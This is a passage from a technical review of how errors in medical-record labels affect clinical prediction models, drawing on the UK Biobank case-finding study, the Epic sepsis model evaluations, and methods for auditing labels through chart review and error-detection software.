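| Relevant alerts | 59 | 3 |
| Alerts that changed practice | 20 | 2 |

MedAware's alerts were far more likely to be relevant than those from the older rule-based system, but the older system produced many more relevant alerts in total, some of which may have been repeats or minor warnings. MedAware ran alongside the older system, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a hospital switched the older system off.

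*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports a 2025 study of MedGuard, a machine-learning system whose alerts include suggested diagnoses. MedGuard produced alerts for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and physicians accepted 57% of the alerts. A physician could accept an alert either by changing the prescription or by adding a missing diagnosis to the record. Adding a diagnosis may leave the treatment unchanged and create a new diagnosis code, which another developer might later use as a disease label. The study had no comparison group.

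### What a trial would have to measure

A trial of an alert filter trained on overrides can't rely on the number of alerts or the acceptance rate. Both would improve even if the filter hid important warnings, because it removes the alerts clinicians tend to reject. The main outcome should be harm from medicines, or at least dangerous orders that reach the patient. Researchers would also need to check whether clinicians ordered the monitoring that a visible alert might have prompted, and whether they re-entered orders they had first dropped.

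The trial should assign whole wards or groups of clinicians to the filter at random. If it randomized single alerts, the same doctor would see both filtered and unfiltered alerts, and any recovery in her attention would affect both groups. The software should log the alerts it hides, so that reviewers can judge a sample without knowing how anyone responded. If 7% of alerts were relevant, as in Seoul, they would have to read about 1,400 to find 100 relevant ones. They would also need firmer criteria than the Seoul reviewers had, and results broken down by how ill the patients were.

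Even after the trial, the filter would have to let some alerts through at random. Clinicians cannot respond to a hidden alert, so it adds no label to the log. Without the random alerts, the hospital could not learn that clinicians had begun to heed a warning they once ignored.

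## What training on recorded diagnoses costs in missed cases

Errors in a label matter most if they change which patients a model finds. Jeong and colleagues tested for this effect in diabetes, chronic kidney disease and anemia by training some models on recorded diagnoses and others on blood results from the same people. They wanted to know how many cases a health service would miss if it used a model trained on recorded diagnoses to decide which undiagnosed people should have a blood test, a task called case finding.

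### Blood tests that no doctor ordered

Ordinary records contain blood results only for patients a clinician chose to test. UK Biobank, a research project, took blood from about 500,000 British volunteers when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010, and tested it under a fixed protocol whether or not anyone suspected an illness. It also links volunteers to their medical records. Jeong and colleagues studied 186,449 volunteers whose general practice (GP) records covered at least the year before enrollment.

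The researchers called a result "disease-range" if it lay beyond a standard threshold. For diabetes, this was an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) of at least 48 mmol/mol. For anemia, it was hemoglobin below 12 g/dL in women or 13 g/dL in men. For kidney disease, two blood markers both had to show reduced filtering. The researchers then looked for any earlier record of the condition, including diagnosis codes, the person's own answers at enrollment and, for diabetes and anemia, relevant prescriptions.

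| | People with a disease-range value | No record at enrollment | Share of these with a record five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 6,663 | 1,245 (19%) | 81% |
| Kidney disease | 1,967 | 628 (32%) | 55% |
| Anemia | 7,600 | 4,694 (62%) | 31% |

The recognition delay is the time between an abnormal value and the first record of the condition. It was usually short for diabetes, but most people whose anemia was initially unrecorded still had no record of it after five years.

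Doctors' judgment about borderline results probably explains some of the missing anemia records. When hemoglobin was less than 0.5 g/dL below the threshold, 23% of the unrecorded cases gained a record within five years, compared with 54% when it was at least 2 g/dL below. But even among people that far below the threshold, 52% had no record at enrollment.

Many GPs also had their own abnormal test result for the patient. Within a year of the GP's first abnormal result, 81% of people with diabetes-range values had a diagnosis recorded, compared with only 37% of those with kidney disease and 38% of those with anemia. If a patient still had no recorded diagnosis when a second abnormal result came at least 90 days later, the chance of getting one within the next year was 36% for kidney disease and 24% for anemia.

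### Recording propensities, measured directly

Because everyone had the blood test, the researchers could estimate the recording propensity, the probability that a person with the disease has it on record, without the assumptions that positive-unlabeled learning needs. Among people with disease-range values, they used age, sex, visits, prescriptions and similar data to predict who had a record. If the propensity were constant, no model could exceed an AUROC of 0.5. Their model reached 0.88 for diabetes, 0.70 for kidney disease and 0.67 for anemia. For diabetes, 20% of people in the lowest tenth of predicted propensity had a record, compared with 98% in the highest tenth.

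These figures overstate how selective clinicians were in making the diagnosis, because a diagnosis leads to more care. Among people with diabetes-range values, 99% of those whose GP had tested their HbA1c in the previous year had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 39% of the others. Many must have had the test because they were already known to have diabetes. A developer would face the same problem, because a model trained on recorded diagnoses can use that follow-up care to identify people who have already been diagnosed.

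Following the unrecorded people forward in time avoids most of this difficulty. Among those with unrecorded anemia, 36% of people in the most deprived areas had a diagnosis recorded within five years, compared with 25% in the least deprived, and 44% of non-white participants did, compared with 30% of white participants. Differences in hemoglobin did not explain either gap, and Jeong and colleagues could not determine why the groups differed. The study of health spending found that a label based on care understated the needs of Black patients, but a developer who expected every label to disadvantage the same groups would have guessed the wrong direction here.

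### One dataset, four labels

The researchers next trained models on the same people's records with four different labels.

| Label | Who counts as a "yes" | Who is in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Anyone with a record by enrollment | Everyone |
| Combined | Anyone with a record or a disease-range value | Everyone |
| Measured | Anyone with a disease-range value | People with no record |
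| Later diagnosis | Anyone who gains a record within a set time, here five years | People with no record |

The inputs were the same for every label and covered demographics, use of health care and the codes entered in the year before enrollment, but not the enrollment blood results. The main models used gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each model scored people it had not trained on, and the researchers counted how many disease-range values they would have found by testing the highest-scoring tenth of people with no recorded diagnosis.

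| Cases found per 1,000 tests | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 7.5 | 3.7 | 30 |
| Recorded label | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Later-diagnosis label | 20.8 | 15.5 | 67.7 |
| Combined label | 18.9 | 14.3 | 76.3 |
| Measured label | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |

Models trained on the recorded label found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anemia than models trained on the measured label. For each case of anemia it found, a clinic would need to test 15 people chosen by the model trained on the recorded label, 11 chosen by the model trained on the measured label, or 33 chosen at random.

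Testing a tenth of the people without a recorded anemia diagnosis would take about 15,400 tests. If a model trained on recorded diagnoses were used to select them, the tests would find about 1,000 of the 4,694 cases. With a model trained on the measured label, they would find about 1,400, so most cases would be missed either way. Recorded diagnoses are still a useful label, since they at least double the yield of random testing, but using them here would miss about 400 more cases than using the measured label.

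The loss remains when borderline results are excluded. Models trained on the recorded label found 48% fewer people with hemoglobin below 11 g/dL than models trained on the measured label, and 32% fewer people with HbA1c of at least 53 mmol/mol. They also did worse in 11 of the 12 combinations of condition and GP data supplier.

The result depended somewhat on the algorithm. With logistic regression, models trained on the recorded label found 22% fewer cases of diabetes and 21% fewer of anemia than models trained on the measured label, but the two tied for kidney disease. That tie probably reflects a poor fit, because each measured-label model had only about 500 positive examples and hundreds of sparse columns of codes. Without those columns, the recorded-label model found 17% fewer cases of kidney disease.

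### Why a longer record did not help

Missing diagnoses account for only part of the gap between the recorded and measured models, because the two also train on different people. Comparing the recorded and combined labels is a fairer test of missing diagnoses alone, since both use the same people and differ only in whether an unrecorded case counts as a "yes". Models trained on the recorded label found 20% fewer cases of diabetes, 8% fewer of kidney disease and 15% fewer of anemia than those trained on the combined label.

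The rest may come from differences between diagnosed and undiagnosed patients. A model can learn to recognize diabetes by the prescriptions, check-ups and related codes that follow a diagnosis, which an undiagnosed person doesn't have. The researchers' tests with fewer inputs fit this explanation.

| Cases found per 1,000 tests | Recorded label, basic inputs | Recorded label, all inputs | Measured label, basic inputs | Measured label, all inputs |
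|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 16.2 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.5 |
| Kidney disease | 11.2 | 13.2 | 12.9 | 17.1 |
| Anemia | 65.2 | 64.7 | 72.9 | 91.6 |

The basic inputs were mostly demographic and administrative. When each person's use of care and code history were added, the anemia model trained on measured labels detected about a quarter more cases, while the one trained on recorded labels detected no more. The extra inputs contained information about who was anemic, but the model trained on recorded labels did not learn to use it. The study did not test whether adding more patients, rather than more information about each patient, would have the same effect.

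### Who was found

Changing the label also changed who would have had a test. Switching from the recorded label to the measured one raised the share of unrecorded cases the anemia model found from 12% to 23% in men and from 25% to 43% in people under 55. But among the 48 people under 55 with unrecorded kidney disease, the share found fell from 12% to 4%.

For diabetes, the whole gain came from non-white participants. The recorded-label model selected 26% of them for testing and found 32% of their cases, while the measured-label model selected 74% and found 89%. Among white participants, both models found about 18% of cases.

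The measured-label model had come close to a rule of testing non-white people, which makes this result look like a larger correction of bias than it was. Among non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, about 2.6% had a diabetes-range value, compared with 3.1% of those the model selected, so within this group it did little better than chance. Some South Asian and Black people may also have a higher HbA1c than white people with the same blood sugar. If so, the measured label would also contain an error that depends on the patient, and some of the additional "cases" would be people whose blood sugar was no higher than that of white participants below the threshold.

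### When a test picks the wrong model

Outside a project like UK Biobank, developers don't have blood test results for everyone, so they usually check their models against later diagnoses. Jeong and colleagues found that, for anemia, checking against diagnoses would favor a different model than checking against blood tests.

| Label used to train the anemia model | AUROC for low hemoglobin at enrollment | AUROC for a recorded diagnosis within five years |
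|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.710 | 0.634 |
| Combined | 0.678 | 0.648 |
| Recorded | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Later diagnosis | 0.628 | 0.696 |

When the models were scored against later diagnoses, the best at detecting anemia ranked last and the worst ranked first. Label errors occurring at a constant rate could not reverse the ranking, because they shrink every model's AUROC toward 0.5 without changing the order. A developer who used later diagnoses to compare training on recorded labels with training on measured ones would have seen scores of 0.642 and 0.634, respectively, and would have had no reason to pay for blood tests.

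Slow recording is only one cause of the reversal. The study's counts imply that about 85% of the people newly recorded as anemic within five years had normal hemoglobin at enrollment, so most of them probably became anemic later. A model that predicts those cases may be valuable for prevention, but it is the wrong model for deciding whom to test today. The AUROC for later diagnoses doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

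The evidence for recorded labels is strongest for diabetes. The model trained on the later-diagnosis label found about as many cases as the one trained on the measured label (20.8 and 20.5 per 1,000 tests), and the two had nearly the same AUROC for diabetes-range values at enrollment. GPs had recorded four in five of the missing cases within five years, so waiting for the diagnosis was a fair substitute for a blood test. GPs recorded kidney disease more slowly, and the later-diagnosis label closed part of the gap.

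Even for diabetes, the recorded date of a new diagnosis can be later than the start of the disease. Of the people whose diabetes was first recorded in the year after enrollment, 48% already had a diabetes-range value when they enrolled. A model that seemed to predict diabetes in these people would have been detecting diabetes they already had.

### How far correction helps

Correcting for recording propensity takes an extra step in case finding, because only people without a record are candidates for testing. Their chance of being sick is

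P(sick | no record, x) = (P(sick | x) − P(recorded | x)) / (1 − P(recorded | x)).

Patient A, who seldom sees a doctor, has a 30% chance of disease and a 9% chance of a recorded diagnosis. If she has no recorded diagnosis, her chance of disease is 21/91, or 23%. Patient B, who sees a doctor every month, has a 15% chance of disease and a 13.5% chance of a recorded diagnosis. If B has no recorded diagnosis, the chance of disease is 1.5/86.5, or 1.7%. A is then about 13 times as likely as B to be sick, yet a model trained on recorded diagnoses would still rank B ahead of A for testing.

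The researchers applied this formula to their recorded-label models. They used the blood results to estimate the propensity and left the code history out of the inputs. These are the results for gradient boosting.

| Cases found per 1,000 tests | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded label, no correction | 15.7 | 14.3 | 67.1 |
| Divided by the propensity only | 16.0 | 14.7 | 70.3 |
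| Full correction | 16.1 | 16.6 | 80.7 |
| Measured label | 19.4 | 17.4 | 89.7 |

The full correction closed most of the gap for kidney disease and more than half of it for anemia. It did almost nothing for diabetes, although it did help when the model was a logistic regression. The simpler remedy, dividing by the propensity, did little for any condition.

These corrections needed blood results from people whom no doctor had chosen to test, and a developer who has such results could train on them directly. The researchers therefore compared the two approaches when only a random tenth of the training participants (roughly 14,000 people) had blood results. For anemia, a logistic regression model trained directly on those results found 66 cases per 1,000 tests. The corrected model found 62, and an uncorrected model trained on everyone's recorded diagnoses found 57, despite having ten times as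 many labels. For diabetes and kidney disease, direct training and correction did about equally well, and neither clearly beat the uncorrected model.

### What one blood test can establish

A single blood test does not establish a diagnosis. UK Biobank retested some volunteers a few years later, and of those who had first tested in the anemia range and still had no recorded diagnosis, only 26% tested in that range again. The figure was 70% for kidney disease and 43% for diabetes, though the diabetes group had only 23 people. Many of the "missed" anemia cases may have been temporary or due to chance variation. However, the recorded label's disadvantage was larger at stricter thresholds, where such variation matters less, which suggests that the variation did not cause it.

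The researchers trained and tested every model only on UK Biobank volunteers, who are healthier and less deprived than the British population. But disease also goes unrecorded outside this group. Jeong and colleagues cite a national audit in England and Wales in which 30% of people whose blood tests met the criteria for moderate to severe kidney disease had no code for it. The UK Biobank study also can't show how much patients would gain from earlier detection, which depends on whether treatment helps them.

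The study also doesn't isolate billing as a cause. An unrecorded value may reflect a doctor's judgment, an oversight or a gap in the data. The records come from British practices and hospitals, which work under different payment rules from the US hospitals whose anemia codes tripled. The study shows how much worse a model performs when recording is incomplete and selective, whatever the reason.

### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

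In hospital, the recognition delay can be only hours, and clinicians sometimes recognize the disease before the label records it. The best-known example is a sepsis model that the software company Epic released in 2018. Its developers took their cases from hospital stays billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians recognized sepsis, and it also used antibiotics as an input.

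Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Researchers at Michigan, using a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, measured 0.63 in nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked whether the model could identify sepsis before a clinician suspected it. They examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of suspicion. In 85% of the sepsis stays, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

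| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sepsis-related order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model ranked patients well once their sepsis was established and no better than chance before anyone had acted.

Reliance on clinicians' orders may not explain the whole fall in AUROC, because any model has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model without clinicians' orders, using vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which is consistent with that model relying partly on orders. The scoring method may also have contributed. The researchers gave each stay its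 highest score before the cutoff. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within five hours, while the other patients stayed a median of 86 hours and so probably had more chances to reach a high score.

### A new label for the same disease

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses gradient boosting, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Its label is Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The old version performed worse at all four systems. By August 2025,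 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

A better label may explain some of the improvement, but Epic changed the algorithm and added local training at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently in a Massachusetts health system, so its scores could not influence the doctors. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they tested only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they tested only predictions made before the first lactate order. A summary measure of precision rose under the lactate restriction, so the mix of patients probably changed too, which makes the size of the drop hard to interpret.

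They also scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. Of 198,494 hospital visits, 5,832 counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3 (model AUROC 0.89), 3,881 under the CDC's surveillance definition (0.85) and 2,366 under a version of Medicare's quality measure (0.94). The patients and the model were the same in each test, so a single published AUROC means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

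The new label still depends on what clinicians do. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if a clinician ordered a body fluid culture and the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient with untreated sepsis therefore counts as a "no" in both the training data and the test. An AUROC measured before the first order shows that the model can predict sepsis that clinicians later treat, but not whether it can detect sepsis that they miss altogether, which is where an alert could help most.

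The labeled onset time is also debatable. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alert three hours before the labeled onset counts as early in a test, but would be four hours late by these clinicians' judgment. People who know they are reading about sepsis cases may be quicker to treat than doctors on a busy ward, so the real difference could be smaller.

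Measured performance also depends on how researchers summarize the scores from a patient's stay. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.86 for the new version when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they evaluated every prediction separately. The second method is closer to the situation of a nurse who sees one score at one moment.

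Finally, an alert can affect the label used to judge it. At the four health systems, doctors saw the new model's alerts during the study. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient became more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert became more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced.

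### Models trained on whole medical histories

Developers have also begun to train models on long sequences of diagnosis codes, much as they train language models on text. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, an adapted version of the language model GPT-2. Each person's history lists their diagnoses, the age at which each was first recorded, and their sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. From this history, the model predicts which of more than 1,000 diagnoses will come next and when.

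The researchers trained the model on 402,799 UK Biobank participants and tested it on other participants, on later years of the same records and on 1.93 million people in Danish registries. Its average AUROC was about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. All of these tests used recorded diagnoses as the correct answers. The Danish results can show that patterns of diagnosis carry over from one country to another, but both countries' records can miss the same kinds of undiagnosed people.

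Shmatko and colleagues point out that the next diagnosis often results from an acute illness or refines an earlier diagnosis within weeks or months. A model can score well on such cases by learning the order in which doctors investigate and record a disease. They also report that Delphi-2M learned biases from its training data, and Jeong and colleagues note the Shmatko team's finding that some of the model's patterns reflect only how the data were collected.

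Jeong and colleagues' figures suggest how large such patterns could be, since both studies use UK Biobank data. In the 186,449 people with good GP records, 32% of those with kidney disease had no record of it. In UK Biobank as a whole, where many participants have no linked GP records, the figure was 62%. The unrecorded share rose from 62% to 75% for anemia but stayed at 19% for diabetes. At least half of Delphi-2M's training participants came from outside the group with good GP records. For them, a missing kidney disease code may mean only that UK Biobank never received their GP's files.

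A model that predicts more than 1,000 diseases is trained on more than 1,000 labels of uneven quality, and an average AUROC doesn't show which ones are poor. Its predictions can still be useful for planning services, but a direct measurement may be a better guide to an individual's current health. In a study by Shmatko and colleagues, a single HbA1c result predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M, even though the test used recorded diagnoses, which Delphi-2M was trained to predict.

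## How a label can be audited

Any team can test a label before training on it, although few can take blood from everyone, as UK Biobank did. The procedure below puts the cheap steps first, so that a team can use their results to decide whether to pay doctors to read charts.

1. Write down the target condition.
2. Trace who or what creates the entry, and why.
3. Run statistical checks on the whole dataset.
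4. Compare a sample of labels with a reference standard.
5. Test whether the error rates differ by patient group, site and date.
6. Keep, repair or replace the label.

### Defining the target and tracing the entry

A usable label definition states what counts as a case, when the condition must be present, which patients are eligible, and what the model is for. A team building a pneumonia model has to decide whether "probable pneumonia" counts, whether an X-ray must confirm it, and whether an infection caught in hospital belongs in the category. Otherwise, each coder or reviewer will decide separately. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labels on scanned documents, traced frequent errors to categories whose boundaries nobody had specified.

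A written definition also helps catch careless search terms. In *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (2025), two clinicians reviewed the terms a program used to find conditions in health records. They rejected "diabetes insipidus", a hormonal disorder unrelated to blood sugar, and entries about relatives' illnesses. An earlier list written by clinicians had matched both.

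Next, the team asks the people who create the entry how they do it, including whether they can skip the field, whether it opens with an answer already selected, and whether anyone gets paid more for one answer than another. The team should also list the dates on which payment rules, menus or software changed, because later checks depend on them.

The software used to write notes may already record where their text came from. The Epic logs that Grattan and colleagues used assign every character to one of 12 sources. In 76% of the notes they reviewed, the physical examination contained copied text, and in 10% the whole examination came from another author. A label such as "lungs clear" taken from one of those notes may describe what a different doctor heard on a different day.

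The log records where text came from, but not whether it is true. A doctor may copy a sentence after checking that it is still true, or type a new one that is wrong. Templated text can include laboratory results imported that morning, which are probably more reliable than text typed from memory.

### Cheap checks and what they miss

Counting how often each value appears can reveal entries that nobody measured, such as respiratory rates that cluster at 18 and 20. Breaking the counts down by ward or staff member helps to distinguish habit from rounding, because a habitual number tends to come from particular people. Counting does not detect a default that is usually right. If most patients have never smoked and the form is preset to "never smoked", the totals will look normal even if nobody asks the question.

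A sudden change in how often a code appears suggests that documentation changed, since the health of a large population rarely changes that quickly. *An AI Method for Assessing Coding Consistency in a Large Dataset*, by Nelson, Yin and colleagues, describes a search for such jumps in the records of the US Veterans Affairs health system. In October 2015, the United States replaced a catalogue of about 14,000 diagnosis codes with one of about 70,000. The researchers grouped equivalent old and new codes, then trained a neural network to predict each group's weekly count from the previous 12 weeks and from 860 other measures, including visits, laboratory tests and prescriptions.

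A group was flagged if its count in the first week after the switch was more than four standard deviations from the prediction. Of 687 groups, 323 (47%) were flagged, and the size of the changes varied widely between sites. A developer who pooled data from both sides of the switch would therefore have labels with different meanings, even after using the official table of equivalent codes.

A jump in a code's frequency doesn't show whether the old or the new coding practice is more accurate. Gradual changes are also easy to miss, for instance when coding software spreads from one department to the next. At a small hospital, random variation can hide a jump or look like one. A code that averages four appearances a month will appear at least eight times in about one month in 20, even if practice doesn't change.

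Comparing sites works best for conditions that a blood test defines. If one hospital codes high potassium far more often than another but their potassium results are similar, as in Toronto and Stanford, the difference probably comes from coding. The comparison can't detect a coding habit that both hospitals share. It can also mislead if the hospitals test different kinds of patients.

Labels can also be checked against treatment. A diabetes code is suspect if the patient has no glucose test, diabetes drug or follow-up visit, while a patient on insulin without the code may be a missed case. But mild disease often needs no treatment, which was the weakness of comparing anemia codes with transfusions. A prescription also doesn't show that the patient took the drug. *Auditable large language model curation of clinical notes* had to use notes to separate patients who took a prescribed weight-loss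 or diabetes drug from those who never started it.

### How many charts to read

These checks describe groups of patients. To learn how often the label is wrong, the team needs people to judge individual cases without knowing their labels.

In the hypothetical group of 10,000 patients used earlier, 780 have the code and 9,220 do not. Suppose reviewers read 200 randomly chosen charts from the coded patients and confirm the disease in 154. The PPV is 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 82%. That is precise enough for most purposes, but it doesn't tell us anything about the patients the code missed.

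The reviewers then read 200 charts from the 9,220 uncoded patients and find nine cases, or 4.5%, which gives an estimate of 415 missed patients overall. Because they found only nine cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 8.3%, or about 220 to 770 missed patients. With about 600 correctly coded patients, the code's sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 73%.

Reading a larger share of the charts from patients who are more likely to have the disease narrows this range. Suppose 1,000 of the uncoded patients have a clue to the disease, such as a related drug, an abnormal test or a mention in a note. Reviewers read 50 charts from this group and find 18 cases. They read 150 from the other 8,220 patients and find one.

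Each chart then counts for the number of patients it represents. A chart from the group with clues stands for 20 patients (1,000 divided by 50), and one from the other group stands for about 55 (8,220 divided by 150). The estimate is 18 × 20 + 1 × 55, or 415 again. If the team applied the unweighted rate of 19 in 200 to all 9,220 patients, it would estimate 876 missed patients, more than twice as many.

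| Uncoded charts read | Cases found | Missed patients, 95% interval | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 9 | 220 to 770 | 44% to 73% |
| 50 with a clue, 150 without | 18 and 1 | 290 to 700 | 46% to 68% |
| 400 at random | 18 | 260 to 650 | 48% to 69% |
| 100 with a clue, 300 without | 36 and 2 | 320 to 590 | 51% to 65% |

Oversampling likely cases improves the estimate nearly as much as doubling the number of charts. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from patients whose records contain no clue, since finding one case in 150 of their charts is compatible with anywhere from about 10 to 300 missed patients in that group. Skipping this group would save time, but it would hide the errors the audit is meant to find, because patients who seldom see a doctor, like A in the earlier example, leave few clues. *On Using Large Language Models* guarded against this by drawing half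 of its charts from patients who were not engaging with the health system.

A published audit shows how much weighting can change a sensitivity estimate. In *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, a language model screened 210,761 clinical summaries in two steps for signs of brain disease or cognitive impairment. Reviewers read 100 summaries and reported a sensitivity of 96%, because the model had flagged 43 of the 45 positive ones. But only 25 of the 100 came from the roughly 193,000 summaries that the model cleared at the first step, and two of those 25 were positives it had missed. If the 25 were a random sample, weighting each group by its size would put the sensitivity at about a third, with a plausible range of 13% to 63%.

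Reviewers also make mistakes, which distort the estimate most when the disease is rare. If the reviewers of 200 random uncoded charts wrongly counted 2% of the healthy patients as cases, they would report about 13 cases instead of nine. The estimated number of missed patients would rise from 415 to about 590. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which experts' judgments varied by 5% to 40%, depending on the specialty. If two people read each chart separately, the team can measure their disagreement, and a third can settle the disputed cases.

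Even perfect reviewers can find only what the chart contains. If nobody tested a patient for anemia, reviewers will not find it in her chart. To check for missed cases, the team may need to offer the test to a random sample of patients.

### Do the errors follow the patient?

An overall sensitivity or PPV can't show whether a label's error rates vary across groups, sites or periods. The team needs a separate estimate for each one that matters, which requires reviewing many more charts.

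Suppose a code has a PPV of 77% at one hospital and 64% at another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, reviewers would need to read about 190 coded charts from each. If the gap were only five points, they would need about 1,200 from each. Finding no significant difference in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is constant.

Differences in sensitivity are harder to find because reviewers need confirmed cases, including uncoded ones. Detecting a difference between 70% sensitivity in one group and 50% in another takes about 90 confirmed cases per group. If a tenth of patients have the disease, reviewers must read about 900 random charts per group to find that many. They can read fewer charts by starting with cases from a source that doesn't depend on the code, such as scan reports or laboratory results, and counting how many have the code. This method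 covers only patients who were tested, so it probably understates the differences between people who see doctors often and people who don't.

With several hundred confirmed cases, the team can also test whether a model can predict which cases have the code, as Jeong and colleagues did. The model's inputs should come from before the diagnosis.

The team should choose its comparisons in advance, because if it tests 20 groups that don't really differ, one will typically look different by chance at the usual 5% significance threshold. The dates of software and payment changes are obvious places to divide the sample.

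### Software that flags suspect labels

Because chart review is slow, many researchers would like software to find the wrong labels. The best-known method is confident learning, which *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes as a staple of the field. Researchers usually divide the data into parts, train a model on all but one of them, and use it to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeat this for each part, so that every patient has a prediction from a model that was not trained on her label.

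The method then sets a threshold for each label, normally the average probability that the model gives that label among patients who carry it. If a patient is labeled "no" but her predicted probability of "yes" is above the threshold for "yes", the software counts her label as a likely error. It also uses these counts to estimate how often each kind of error occurs.

Comparing labels with a model's predictions works well for finding errors when they are rare and scattered. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious signs of a disease and 900 have the code for it. A model trained on these records will give each patient about a 90% probability of having the code, which conflicts with the labels of the 100 who lack it.

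Now suppose that the 1,000 patients seldom see a doctor, and only 300 have the code. A model that perfectly estimates the probability of having the code gives each patient 30%. The 700 wrong labels look normal because "no" is the usual label for such patients. A simpler program that flagged any label with a probability below 50% would flag the 300 correct labels.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* found that errors in the dataset's document labels were frequent and consistent, so the model learned them and was highly confident in the wrong labels. The researchers concluded that they needed human review to measure the error rate. Their data were not medical, but a billing rule or a menu default can produce the same kind of repeated error in clinical records.

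There are other reasons not to rely on these programs alone. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) found that confident learning favored precision over recall, so it missed many wrong labels, particularly when label errors had already weakened the model. According to *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026), no single detector performs best across datasets, and the results depend on the type of noise. A team therefore needs to know something about the errors in its data before it can tell which detector is suitable.

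When a model and a code disagree strongly, the code is still often right. *Machine-Learned Codes from EHR Data Predict Hard Outcomes* (2025) trained a neural network on Veterans Affairs records to predict which broad categories of disease a visit's codes would fall into. For each of three categories, the researchers selected 50 visits with very high scores but no code in that category, and 50 with very low scores that did have one. A physician who read the notes agreed with the model on 68% of the selected visits for the ear disease category, 64% for infections and 58% for respiratory disease.

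Automatically replacing the codes in these visits with the model's answers would have introduced an error in about a third or more of the visits. The software is more useful for choosing which charts people should read first. But charts selected this way can't provide an overall error rate, and they exclude every case in which the model and the code make the same error.

### Language models as chart reviewers

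Language models can read far more charts than doctors can, and in some recent studies they agree with experts almost as well as experts agree with each other. *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* tested a model that extracted signs and symptoms from 303 admission notes. Its kappa against the main physician reviewer was 0.69, compared with 0.73 between two physicians. The model found 70% of the symptoms that the physician recorded. Its accuracy was 99.3%, but high accuracy was easy to reach because most of the possible symptoms were absent from any given note. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026) also reported near-human agreement when GPT-5.2 labeled 17 kinds of neurological problem in 100 notes from one medical center.

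The models' mistakes can run in one direction, which matters more for training labels than the number of mistakes. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a human annotator checked a language model's verdicts on 300 computer-generated texts. Nineteen of the model's 51 positive verdicts were false, and it missed no cases. It often treated symptoms as proof of a diagnosis. An annotator reversed 82% of the 1,084 positive verdicts that were based only on symptoms in generated texts.

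Similar error totals can hide differences in the kinds of errors found. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) compared human reviewers with a language model on finding errors in the dates assigned to events in 52 psychiatric notes. The people found 608 errors and the model found 602, but the model missed 169 of the 175 errors in which a date was more specific than the note justified, mostly for medicines that patients had taken before admission. Its total was close to the human total because it flagged other things.

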